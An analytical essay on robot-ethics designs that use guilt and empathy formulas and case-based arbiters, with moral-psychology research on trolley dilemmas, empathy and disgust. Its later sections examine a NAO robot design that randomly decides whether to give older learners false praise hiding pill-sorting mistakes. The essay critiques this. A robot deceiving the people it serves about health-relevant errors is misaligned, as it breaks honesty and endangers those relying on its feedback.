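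In one comparison, hurting a friend with a stinging remark and losing a borrowed jacket had almost the same power to cause guilt, 0.842 and 0.819. The remark scored higher on norm violation, while losing the jacket scored higher on the wish to make amends. A pill trainer's guilt score could likewise be the same after telling a lie as after overlooking a misplaced pill. Guilt about the lie is a reason to be honest next time, while guilt about the oversight is a reason to check more carefully. An arbiter that receives only the total can't distinguish the two cases, so the robot should keep the components as well.

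### The same formula for empathy

Arkin and colleagues chose this model from the psychological literature largely because it has a guilt threshold, as their own design did. They made one important change. They kept the right-hand side of the first equation and replaced the logit of a probability with an amount:

Guilt = a(β − θ)

In the project paper, Arkin and colleagues use the same form for empathy:

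Empathy = a(β − θ)

The symbols carried over, but nearly all of them changed their meaning.

| Symbol | Students' questionnaire | Guilt in the armed robot | Empathy in the 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Logit of the chance of reporting guilt | Amount of guilt to add | Amount of empathy |
| Components of β | Norm violation, worry, wish to make amends | Casualties and damage | Appraisals of the situation, norms, the other person and the act, and the inclination to support that person |
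| σ (weights) | Estimated from the answers | Set by the designer | Any value from zero upwards |
| θ | The person's threshold | Set at the start of the mission | Set for the robot at the start |
| a | A whole number from 1 to 3 | 0 to 1, lower for important missions | 0 to 1, tied to the need for an empathic response |
| τ | Estimated from the answers | Operator's input | User's input |

Suppose the robot in the pill-sorting lesson uses two components. It rates the learner's visible frustration at 0.8 and her readiness to give up at 0.5. The designer has given these components weights of 1 and 2, and the constant is 0. The power of the situation is then:

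β = (1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) + 0 = 1.8

With a threshold of 1.0 and a scale of 0.5, the robot's empathy is 0.5 × (1.8 − 1.0) = 0.4. If the designer sets the threshold at 2.0 instead, the result is 0.5 × (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.1.

In the students' model, a negative result is perfectly ordinary. A logit of −0.1 means a 48% chance of reporting the emotion, and a logit of 0.4 means 60%. It is much less clear what an empathy level of −0.1 would be, and the project paper gives no rule for negative amounts. A designer could deal with them in at least three ways:

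- Treat every negative result as zero, so that the robot has no empathy until the learner's distress passes the threshold.
- Keep the negative number and add it to a running total. Four lessons at −0.1 would then cancel one at 0.4, as if mild frustration made up for severe frustration.
- Convert the result back into a probability, which is never negative.

The choice can change what the robot does. Suppose the arbiter puts kindness first whenever empathy is above 0.3. With a threshold of 1.0, empathy is above 0.3 whether the designer uses 0.4 or converts it to 0.60. With a threshold of 2.0, the first method gives 0 and the robot stays honest, but the third gives 0.48 and the robot comforts her. Treating negative results as zero is probably best because it keeps the plain meaning of a threshold.

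### Adding up empathy over time

The adaptor's running total is also a poor measure of empathy. If the learner is equally frustrated in ten lessons and each adds 0.4, the total reaches 4.0, although she is no more upset than at the start. Arkin and colleagues list the accumulation of emotion among the problems their arbiter must solve. They also want the arbiter to account for how a game with one's child can evoke different emotions on different days, depending on the parent's patience and mood.

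One remedy is to let the total fade. If the robot halves it before each lesson and then adds 0.4, the total goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and never exceeds 0.8. After a calm lesson, which adds nothing, the total falls again.

Fading is less suitable for guilt. A robot whose guilt halved every day could go back to comforting lies within a week without repairing any harm. It would be better to lower guilt when the robot repairs the harm. Arkin and colleagues describe a model of this kind, which David Amodio and others developed in 2006 to study guilt about prejudice. In that model, a person who realizes they have wronged someone wants less contact with them until a chance to repair the damage arises, and then wants more. Under this model, a guilty robot trainer would look for a chance to tell the learner which pill it had let pass. Arkin and colleagues judged most of the psychological models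 they found to be unsuitable for their work, but a robot that returns to the same person every week has more opportunities for repair than an armed helicopter.

### What could justify the step

The robot uses a model of who reports guilt on a questionnaire as a control signal. Even treating the model's probability of guilt as an amount of guilt is hard to defend. The students rated each answer from 0 to 3, but Smits and De Boeck merged the ratings into yes and no before fitting the model, so it contains no direct information about how strong the guilt was. A rise in the logit from 2 to 4 means that the share of people reporting guilt goes from 88% to 98%. The robot's formula would treat the same rise as a doubling of guilt, which nothing in the study supports.

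Replacing the components weakens the connection to psychology further. Worry had the largest weight among the students, but the armed robot has no counterpart to it, only counts of casualties and damage. The estimated weights don't apply to those counts, so the designers had to make up their own. The design keeps only a weighted sum, a threshold and a scale from the psychology, all of which an engineer could have devised without research on guilt.

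It is also unclear how a level of emotion should lead to an action. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how guilt produces ethical behaviour. In another part of the dissertation, Smits compared people's reported inclination to be verbally aggressive with whether they said they would act on it, and found that the effect of the inclination on behaviour differed from person to person. Whether people held back depended mainly on who they were. If guilt works the same way, even a perfect measurement of it would not determine what the robot should do, so the designer would have to add a rule for that.

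The evidence for empathy is weaker still, because the study behind the formula measured only guilt. Smits and De Boeck thought their approach could be used for other emotions, but left it to future research to test whether a single-threshold model would fit them. Arkin and colleagues gave their armed robot no variable for compassion because, they said, few models of that emotion were available. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse for robots that care for children or older adults. The 2019 formula includes empathy by adapting the components of guilt. The judgement of oneself becomes a judgement of the other person, and the wish to make amends becomes an inclination to support her. The project paper calls the result a "first approximation".

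Jason Wilson and Matthias Scheutz had already published a separate model of empathy in 2015, for moral judgements about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The project paper cites their work only as an example of using such dilemmas to study human decisions, and does not compare its own formula with theirs.

The best defence of the formula is that a control signal doesn't have to match human psychology if the robot behaves better with it than without it. Arkin and colleagues argue roughly this for the adaptor, saying that a robot that can stop using its weapons after unexpected harm is better than one that can't. This is a fair argument for a weapon, because the adaptor can only make the robot more restrained. They also expect that designers could later set the numbers by simulation or by reinforcement learning,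 in which software adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn a reward.

For the pill-sorting robot, the practical defence needs evidence. Researchers could record fifty lessons and ask experienced trainers to rate how much sympathy each learner's situation called for. They could fit the formula's weights and threshold to half of the recordings and test whether it predicts the trainers' ratings for the rest. They would then need to compare a robot that uses the formula with one that responds directly to its estimate of the learner's frustration, since the formula is useful only if it leads to better decisions than its inputs alone.

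## Whether emotions move people between duty and consequences

The plan to let emotions choose a robot's moral theory draws on the claim that feelings such as empathy move people between judging by duty and judging by consequences. If the claim is false, the robot might still work, but its designers would lose one of their main reasons for expecting it to. Psychologists have tested similar claims since 2001, mostly with stories about runaway trolleys.

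### The trolley and the footbridge

In the trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would flip the switch, but most would not push the stranger. A utilitarian who counts only deaths has to treat the two cases alike, because in both, one person dies to save five.

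Kantians can say that pushing uses the stranger as a means, while the person on the side track just happens to be there. But *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001), describes a third case that counts against this explanation. In this case, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Most people still approve of flipping the switch, even though doing so now uses that person as a means.

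Greene and colleagues proposed that people judge the two cases differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death is more upsetting than the thought of flipping a switch. They ran two brain-scanning experiments, each with nine participants, who judged 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas involved "personal" harm, such as throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Others were moral but "impersonal", such as keeping the money from a lost wallet, and the rest were not moral, such as choosing between a bus and a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, participants also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject one. Greene and colleagues interpreted the delay as the time needed to overcome an emotional reaction.

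Greene developed these results into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, quotes his view that deontological judgements "are driven primarily by intuitive emotional responses", while slower, controlled reasoning supports consequentialist ones. "Deontological" here describes the answer, not how someone reached it. A person who recoils from pushing the stranger gives a deontological answer, but probably without reasoning from Kant's principles.

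Even if Greene's theory is right, it is an awkward model for a robot that uses emotion to choose between the two moral theories, because emotion there produces one of the two competing answers. A robot that copied Greene's account of people would become more Kantian whenever its emotions grew stronger, and no emotion would move it towards utilitarianism.

The 2001 evidence is also weaker than its influence suggests. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that other researchers reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma. They found that the effect came from a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the harm, and that it disappeared when those were removed. Activity in the brain areas is also weak evidence of emotion, because some of them belong to a network that is active when people keep detailed information in mind, whatever its emotional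 tone. Five professional philosophers examined a set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's and found that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

### Patients with little guilt or empathy

Brain scans can show that emotion accompanies a moral judgement, but not that it causes one. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested whether emotion influences moral judgement by studying six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region that people need for normal social emotions. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, and such patients usually still know the ordinary moral rules. But a neuropsychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. The researchers compared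 the six with 12 healthy people and 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain.

All three groups gave similar answers to non-moral and impersonal dilemmas. The patients were more willing to approve of personal harm, and the difference came from 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. In these, their odds of approving were 4.70 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other brain-damaged group. For example, if 25% of the healthy group approved of some harm, the first ratio would mean that about 61% of the patients did.

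In eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient rejected the harm. Healthy people had rated the acts in both sets of dilemmas as about equally upsetting. Emotion therefore seems to matter most when a rule against harm conflicts with the greater good, which is when the robot would use its arbiter. This is the best psychological evidence for the design, although it comes from only six patients.

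*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal. Both results fit the idea that more emotion means more refusals to harm, but neither shows an emotion that makes people count lives more carefully. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* notes that some studies of patients with other brain injuries found no utilitarian bias.

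People who lose social emotions can still act out of frustration rather than calculation. Koenigs and colleagues discuss the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with the same kind of damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they could not control their frustration. Treating emotion as a single quantity that rises or falls would be a mistake, because the injury weakened their compassion and guilt but left them quicker to anger.

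### Comedy clips and compassionate people

Valdesolo and DeSteno, in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), changed the moods of healthy people. They showed 79 participants five minutes of either the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village, and then presented both trolley dilemmas. Ten of the 41 comedy viewers approved of pushing the man, compared with three of the 38 documentary viewers, so the odds of approval were 3.8 times as high after the comedy. The clip made no difference in the switch case, where large majorities of both groups approved.

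This experiment comes closest to emotional switching, since a change of feeling apparently changed people's answers. But if one fewer comedy viewer had approved, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The clip also had nothing to do with the man on the bridge. A robot that worked this way might lie to a learner because its last game of Connect Four went well, which is a reason to keep unrelated moods out of the arbiter. Valdesolo and DeSteno say that whether a feeling improves or biases a decision depends on how relevant it is.

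Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, studied lasting differences between people. They asked 1,339 volunteers to answer trolley dilemmas and a questionnaire that measures four aspects of empathy. These are empathic concern (the tendency to feel warmth and compassion for others), taking another person's perspective, feeling distress oneself, and imagining oneself as a fictional character.

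Only empathic concern differed between people who would push and people who would not, with average scores of 20.5 and 24.4. Gleichgerrcht and Young put the gap at 0.51 standard deviations, although their published averages imply about 0.7. Even at 0.7, a randomly chosen person who would push would score higher than a randomly chosen person who would not about three times in ten. The result held in a second sample of 896 people, who judged a case of toxic fumes in a hospital and a case of smothering a crying baby to save people hiding from soldiers.

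The answers also show how many people change sides between the two trolley cases:

| Answers | Share of volunteers | Average empathic concern |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch, but don't push | 45.3% | 24.7 |
| Refuse both | 37.7% | 24.2 |
| Approve of both | 15.9% | 20.5 |
| Push, but don't flip the switch | 1.1% | 24.2 |

Fewer than half of participants went by consequences in one case and duty in the other, the pattern that the dual-process theory was meant to explain. They scored about the same on empathic concern as people who refused both harms, so empathic concern doesn't predict who will switch. It mainly distinguishes the people who approve of both harms. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013), in *Cold or calculating?*, similarly link some utilitarian answers to a weaker aversion to harming. Someone may be willing to push one person to save five because he minds pushing less, without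 caring more than others do about the five.

A newer study, *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas*, found that people with more empathic concern gave fewer utilitarian answers in personal cases but not in impersonal ones. This held whether they judged as outsiders or had something at stake.

People can also change their answers without a change in feeling. Bartels (2008) found that moral rules affected people's approval of harmful decisions when they saw one option at a time. When they saw both options together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the harm was caused or allowed. A robot that lists every option before choosing always compares the options together.

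### What the disgust experiments found

Disgust offers a cleaner test of whether feelings cause moral judgements, because researchers can induce it with a bad smell or a dirty desk unrelated to the act being judged. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, gathered 51 such studies, 20 of them unpublished, with 5,102 participants. On average, disgust made condemnation harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When they corrected the published results for unsuccessful studies that were probably missing, the estimate was −0.01, effectively zero.

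*The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports that inducing disgust again did not directly make judgements harsher in two later samples totalling 1,412 participants. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.23 between being easily disgusted and judging acts immoral, across data from 72,443 people. But this correlation doesn't show that disgust causes the judgements. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people with strict moral standards may notice more disgusting behaviour, or that political conservatism may explain both traits. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) still calls the debate unresolved.

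These studies mostly measured how harshly people condemn an act, not whether they prefer duty or consequences. Landy and Goodwin describe one experiment that comes closer to the robot's problem. In 2011 Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman wrote dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest, so that disgust opposed sympathy. People's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their answers best. An arbiter that compared the strength of the two emotions would therefore have predicted these people's judgements less well than one that used their beliefs about what would happen.

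Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011) argue in *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers* that particular emotions influence particular kinds of moral judgement, because each emotion involves its own interpretation of events. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin cite, an irritating noise made people condemn harm and unfairness more harshly, while the sound of vomiting affected only their judgements of "impure" acts.

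Daryl Cameron, Kristen Lindquist and Kurt Gray reviewed research of this kind in 2015 and found no good evidence for such specific links. They argued that the apparent matches could come from more general features, such as how unpleasant or arousing a feeling is, and from differences between the scenarios researchers used. If they are right, a designer can't rely on psychology to pair guilt with Kantian ethics and compassion with utilitarianism. Even if Horberg and colleagues are right, the links connect emotions with types of wrongdoing, not with moral theories.

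### What a refusal to push can mean

Someone might refuse to push because a rule forbids killing, or simply because she dislikes intervening. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues designed the CNI model to separate these motives. It describes each answer with three probabilities:

- C is the probability that the person goes by the consequences.
- N is the probability that she follows the moral norm, if she has not gone by the consequences.
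- I is the probability that she does nothing, if neither consequences nor norms have settled the matter.

Researchers estimate C, N and I from several versions of each dilemma. In some versions the norm forbids acting and in others it requires acting, and acting sometimes leads to the better total and sometimes to the worse. False praise in the pill-sorting lesson can illustrate the first kind of conflict, in which a norm forbids an act with better results. The probability that a trainer refuses to give it is:

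P(refuses) = (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × I]

Now suppose a norm of honesty requires the trainer to point out a trivial mistake, although doing so would upset the learner for no benefit. The probability that the trainer speaks up is:

P(speaks up) = (1 − C) × [N + (1 − N) × (1 − I)]

Two trainers with C = 0.2 can refuse to give false praise equally often for different reasons. Anna has N = 0.5 and I = 0.5, while Ben has N = 0 and I = 0.75, and each refuses 60% of the time. Anna also points out the trivial mistake 60% of the time, but Ben does so only 20% of the time because he has no commitment to honesty and mostly prefers to keep quiet. An experiment that used only false praise, or only the footbridge, could not distinguish Anna from Ben.

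*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the model, reports four studies of American online workers in which people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to norms. Empathic concern was not reliably related to sensitivity to consequences or to a preference for inaction. So compassionate people seem to take the five deaths as seriously as others do, but give more weight to the rule against killing. A robot that imitated them would be more reluctant to break a moral rule when its empathy rose, unlike an arbiter that permits a lie because the learner is upset.

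Quinlan and Cohen object that the CNI model doesn't account for mistakes. Someone who tries to save the most people but miscalculates is counted as not caring about consequences. They make a similar objection to the dual-process theory. If half of a group approves of pushing, researchers conclude that this half reasoned as utilitarians, though some of them might have been guessing or thinking about something else, such as what a good person would do.

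The theory's predictions about speed have also held up poorly. In one experiment that Quinlan and Cohen describe, participants gave a quick first answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs, and only about 11% of pairs changed from deontological to utilitarian. Another study, with over 1,400 participants, found that neither time pressure nor an extra mental task changed how often people approved of sacrificing someone. Quinlan and Cohen sometimes overstate their case, calling the theory impossible to falsify while listing predictions that failed. But those failures are a serious problem for the idea that moral judgment is a simple contest between quick emotion and slow calculation.

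Answers to a story may not predict behaviour either. In a laboratory experiment, participants faced two cages and heard that five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse. Only 16% left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of people who only read about the choice. Participants' answers to earlier questionnaires did not predict what they did. This matters for designers who want to set a robot's weights from surveys.

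### Empathy with whom?

The studies fairly consistently link empathic concern to refusing to push in the footbridge case. The designers can't assume the same result holds for the pill-sorting lesson, because the effect of empathy depends on whose suffering a person has in mind.

| Empathy with | Act it favours | Theory that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| The man on the footbridge | Not pushing him | Kantian ethics |
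| The five people on the track | Pushing him | Utilitarianism |
| The learner, who is frustrated now | False praise | Utilitarianism, if a wrong pill would do little harm |
| The same learner, ill next week from a wrong pill | The truth | Kantian ethics, and utilitarianism if the harm is serious |

An arbiter that receives only a level of empathy can't distinguish these rows. Suppose the designer adopts the rule "if empathy is above 0.3, follow utilitarianism", so that the robot tells an upset learner a comforting lie about a misplaced vitamin. On the footbridge, strong empathy with the stranger would make the same robot push him. The opposite rule, "if empathy is above 0.3, follow Kant", protects the stranger but makes the robot refuse the learner the comforting lie because it registers her distress. Under both rules, the robot uses the strength of its empathy to choose a theory, even though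 empathy is a reason to help a particular person.

A designer could record the target of each emotion and have the robot favour whoever would suffer most. This rule would handle the frustrated learner sensibly, but on the footbridge the robot would compare one death with five and push the man unless it gave him extra weight. Comparing suffering is already utilitarian, and giving extra weight to someone the robot would use as a means is a Kantian idea. The designer has therefore decided much of the dispute between the theories before the robot feels or simulates any emotion.

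### The case against empathy

Some critics think empathy is a bad guide even when its target is clear. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares it to a spotlight that vividly shows one person's suffering and leaves everyone else in the dark. It tends to fall on people who are nearby, attractive or similar to ourselves. Empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, because nobody can feel a thousand people's pain a thousand times as strongly as one person's.

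Bloom draws on an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment that would make her more comfortable. Those told to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 article, also called *Against Empathy*. He adds that people can make moral judgements without empathy, as when they condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and that empathy motivates them less than anger or guilt does. He still thinks moral judgements depend on emotion. His argument would support giving a robot guilt more than giving it empathy.

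Much of the disagreement depends on what "empathy" means. Bloom mainly criticizes feeling what another person feels, and he recommends compassion guided by reasoning instead. The empathic concern in Gleichgerrcht and Young's questionnaire and the inclination to support someone in the robot's formula are both closer to compassion. But compassion can also be partial. The Sheri experiment measured feelings such as sympathy and tenderness, so replacing the word "empathy" with "compassion" doesn't remove the problem of partiality.

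People can correct their partiality. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we feel more for those close to us but adjust our moral judgements by taking a more general point of view. Cameron and Keith Payne found in 2011 that people felt less compassion for many victims than for one when they expected to be asked to help, but not otherwise. Some of empathy's apparent insensitivity to numbers may therefore come from people protecting themselves against a burdensome feeling. A robot has no such motive, and a designer could have it sum its empathy across people.

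Partiality can also be appropriate to a role. A trainer should pay more attention to her own learner than to strangers, even if a stranger is unhappier. This justifies the robot's interest in the learner's feelings, but not a decision that puts an absent person at risk. If the learner's husband takes his pills from the same organizer, the robot can see her frustration through its camera but cannot see him. The designer could add empathy for the husband, but the robot would have to set its level by forecasting what a wrong pill would do to him. The utilitarian calculation already requires that forecast, so the emotion would add nothing in his case.

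## How an arbiter could choose a framework from an emotional state

Psychologists haven't established which emotion should lead to which moral theory, so the arbiter's designer has to write that rule with little help from them. The Georgia Tech and Penn State group published two designs that could include such a rule. In the 2019 design, several theories each propose an action, and an arbiter influenced by emotions picks one of the actions. In the 2022 design, someone picks the theory in advance, the arbiter only looks up a similar situation, and a random draw determines whether the robot lies.

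### The 2019 arbiter

Arkin and colleagues planned to show people written descriptions of situations from the pill-sorting lesson and the child's game and store their answers, rather than have the robot add up outcomes or test maxims. Ethics experts would derive a recommendation from each of the three theories, while 100 to 200 members of the public would answer without using a theory. Each stored situation and its recommended actions form a case, and together the cases form the robot's case base. This method is called case-based reasoning because the software handles a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution.

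During a lesson, the robot would work roughly as follows:

1. Find the stored situation that most resembles the present one.
2. Retrieve the action that each theory recommends there.
3. If the theories agree, carry out that action.
4. If they disagree, let the arbiter choose, "biased by the ongoing situation and the moral emotional state" of the people involved.

This way, the designers don't have to write Kant's ethics as a program, because the experts interpret it. But a stored "forbidden" doesn't include the experts' reasoning. If they considered a learner who sorts her own pills, the robot can't tell whether their answer still holds when she sorts her husband's. Arkin and colleagues wanted cases to include explanatory information, which would help a person review the robot's choices, but the software would still need a way to reason from it.

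The last step is the important one, and "biased" could mean two things there. Arkin and colleagues write that emotions select which framework dominates, but also that the amount of empathy sets the bias "towards one ethical action or another". Suppose the learner has made the robot promise not to tell her daughter about her mistakes, and she now becomes frustrated. If empathy only adds weight to one action, the robot becomes more likely to comfort her and the promise is unaffected. If empathy switches the whole robot to utilitarianism, the robot also reconsiders the promise, and would phone the daughter if that did more good. The learner's frustration with the pills would then have weakened her privacy, which nobody intended. Adding weight to an action is therefore the safer reading, although it is less ambitious than the idea in the project's title.

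Neither reading comes with a rule for turning the robot's empathy level into a choice.

### One decision on the NAO robot

In their 2022 design, Chen and colleagues kept the case base but replaced Ross's duties with John Rawls's theory of social justice, the ethics of care (which focuses on relationships and dependence) and virtue ethics (which is based on what a person of good character would do). Together with utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and folk morality, these make six sets of cases. The researchers also kept the name "arbiter", but the module now searches for the most relevant case within a single set, so it no longer settles disagreements between theories.

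The robot describes the situation by whether the learner's performance is acceptable or poor and whether she is calm or frustrated. Each case stores the probabilities, taken from the surveys, of giving false encouragement and of giving an accurate assessment. The figures below are invented and show how many of 20 experts would allow false praise after a poor performance.

| The learner is | Utilitarian cases | Kantian cases |
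|---|---|---|
| Calm | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Frustrated | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Suppose someone has set the robot to use the utilitarian cases, and the learner has just put eight of her 20 pills in the wrong compartments. One decision then goes like this:

1. The situation detection module classes her performance as poor and her mood as frustrated. In numbers, this is the point (1, 1), where acceptable and calm would be (0, 0).
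2. The case selection module measures the distance from this point to each stored case. The case for a poor performance and a frustrated learner is at distance 0. The two cases that differ in one input are at distance 1, and the case for an acceptable performance and a calm learner is at √2, or about 1.41. The module picks the nearest.
3. That case gives false praise a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.4. The action selection module uses a "roulette wheel", on which each action has a slice as large as its probability. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.37, and so selects false praise.
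4. A further draw selects a gesture, using probabilities that the researchers set themselves. NAO then performs it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the design with a different case. The robot again uses the utilitarian set. An older adult has just made a mistake but remains calm, and the software classes the performance as acceptable. The draw selects deception, so NAO hides the mistake and performs a movement called "Happy Motion 1". This is an odd example, because the usual excuse for such a lie is that the truth would upset someone who is already frustrated, and this person is calm.

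The distance calculation is also more elaborate than the problem requires. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only four situations, so if the set has a case for each, there is always an exact match and a four-row table would give the same result. Chen and colleagues suggest that later versions could use graded inputs, but these would not help by themselves. With only those four cases, finding the nearest one is the same as rounding each input to 0 or 1. If the robot registers that 30% of the pills are wrong and that the learner's frustration is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the nearest case is the one for an acceptable performance and a frustrated learner, at distance 0.5. Even 49% wrong pills would count as acceptable. The designers would need to add cases with intermediate values and survey people about them.

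Neither input identifies the misplaced pill. The robot arrives at the same case and the same 60% for a vitamin as for a heart drug, whether or not there is a nurse to check the organizer. The group's later surveys found that the level of risk influences whether people accept deception, so it is strange that the robot leaves risk out.

### Should a random draw decide whether to lie?

Chen and colleagues justify randomness in the robot's gestures on the grounds that a robot that made the same happy movement after every box of pills would soon become tiresome. This is a good reason to vary the gestures, but it has no bearing on whether the robot should tell the truth, so choosing randomly between lying and honesty needs a separate justification.

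The survey share measures how far the experts disagree, not how often lying is right. None of the 12 experts who would allow the lie recommended lying to this learner on three days out of five, and the eight who objected did not mean that two honest days would make up for the rest. The 12 may also have no objection to the truth, in which case all 20 experts accept honesty and only 12 accept the lie. A random draw makes sense only if the 12 think that the robot ought to lie, rather than merely that it may.

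Even then, always following the larger group would do better. Suppose the probability that lying is right in this situation were 60%. A robot that always lied would have a 60% chance of being right each time, while one that lied 60% of the time would have only a 52% chance, since (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52.

The draw also gives small minorities a large influence over time. If only one expert in 20 would allow the lie, the robot gives false praise with probability 0.05 each time the learner does badly. If she does badly in every weekly lesson for a year, the probability that it lies to her at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The other 19 experts would probably be dismayed by that result.

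She would also trust the robot's praise less. Suppose she sorts half of her boxes correctly, and the robot praises all of those and 60% of the others. It then praises 80% of her boxes, but only 62.5% of those are right. If she knew this, she would learn little from hearing "well done", since half of her boxes are right anyway.

*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* (2022), a text by the same research group for a philosophy and computing conference, offers an argument for the draw. It proposes that when people cannot agree on the right course, a robot could do something that at least some of them would consider reasonable, though this is easier to defend when the stakes are low. That seems right for Connect Four, where the robot could let a child win now and then without much harm, and an unpredictable opponent is more fun anyway. The argument doesn't carry over to medicine. For pills, the designers could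 keep the wheel for the gestures and have the robot lie only if nearly all the experts required it, which would hardly ever happen.

### The missing switch

The 2022 design still lacks the switch proposed in 2019, which would use emotions to choose between the theories. Chen and colleagues call moral emotions "a novel extension". They were still implementing the rest of the architecture and planned to test it on physical robots.

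The 2022 design treats the learner's frustration as a fact about the situation. In the invented table, frustration raises the utilitarian probability of false praise from 30% to 60%, because some utilitarians think a lie does more good when the learner is upset. Any sensible moral theory would take the frustration into account, and doing so requires no change of theory.

Adding the switch would take little code. Before searching for a case, the robot would compute its empathy and use, for example, the utilitarian cases if the level was above 0.3 and the Kantian cases otherwise. But the learner's frustration would then count twice, first in choosing the theory and then in choosing the case. A calm learner would get the Kantian probability of 5%, and a frustrated one the utilitarian probability of 60%. This is a twelvefold difference, whereas frustration only doubles the probability within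 either theory. A designer could avoid the double counting by removing mood from the case descriptions, but then the utilitarian experts could not take the learner's feelings into account, which they would want to do.

No later paper or thesis by the group appears to describe a working switch. Penn State lists the project as finished. The group's publications after the first design mostly report what people think about deception:

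- In *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality*, also from 2022, Vidullan Surendran and colleagues write that a robot "may one day" use features of an interaction to determine which framework to apply.
- Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, treat the person's emotional state as one possible influence on the right decision, alongside age and risk. They call it largely an open question whether findings about how people should treat each other carry over to robots.
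- Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Robot Do?*, put the group's scenarios to six large language models and compared the answers with those of people. They didn't build the arbiter.
- Cruz and colleagues could draw no specific conclusion about whether the deceived person's emotional state affects how acceptable people find the deception.

The last result is awkward for the original plan, because that emotional state was supposed to signal which framework to use. Arkin and colleagues had also intended to evaluate each framework separately and compare the results with those of the combined, emotion-guided robot. Nobody could run that comparison without the switch, so it remains open whether several frameworks work better than one.

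Borenstein and colleagues briefly mention a simpler possibility. The type of framework people apply seems to depend on features of the scenario, such as whether it concerns healthcare or a game. A robot could use Kantian cases whenever it handles medicine and utilitarian cases whenever it plays Connect Four. It would still switch frameworks, but based on the task instead of an emotion. A robot can identify a pill organizer far more reliably than a feeling, and a learner can't change the task by expressing an emotion.

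### Misread frustration

An arbiter of the 2019 kind would have to estimate the learner's mood, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the learner is frustrated a fifth of the time, and that a seemingly good detector flags 80% of frustrated moments and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones. In 100 moments, it flags 16 of the 20 frustrated ones and eight of the 80 calm ones, so a third of its flags are false. With the switch and the table above, each false flag after a poor performance raises the probability of false praise from 5% to 60%, even though the learner was calm enough to hear the truth.

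Emotions are hard to judge from faces during the pill-sorting lesson. Someone trying to read small print on a label will frown and squint, which looks a lot like frustration. Parkinson's disease, one of the conditions for which patients practise pill sorting, often reduces facial movement, so a patient may look blank even when she is very upset. A detector trained mostly on younger, healthy faces could therefore mistake squinting for frustration in some patients and miss real distress in others.

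Hiding a dangerous error from a calm learner is worse than telling a frustrated one the truth at a bad moment, so the designer should require strong evidence of frustration before the robot relaxes any rule about honesty. The robot could also ask the learner how she is getting on. She might not answer candidly, but she can judge her own mood better than the robot can from camera images.

### Feigned frustration

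People would also learn what the robot responds to. A learner who is bored with the lesson could sigh, push the organizer away and hear that her pills are in order. She could discover this without knowing any ethical theory, because the robot would reward the sigh each time. A child who loses at Connect Four would probably work it out within an afternoon, and the robot would then be training the child to sulk.

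A learner who is genuinely upset would have to hide her distress to get accurate information about her pills.

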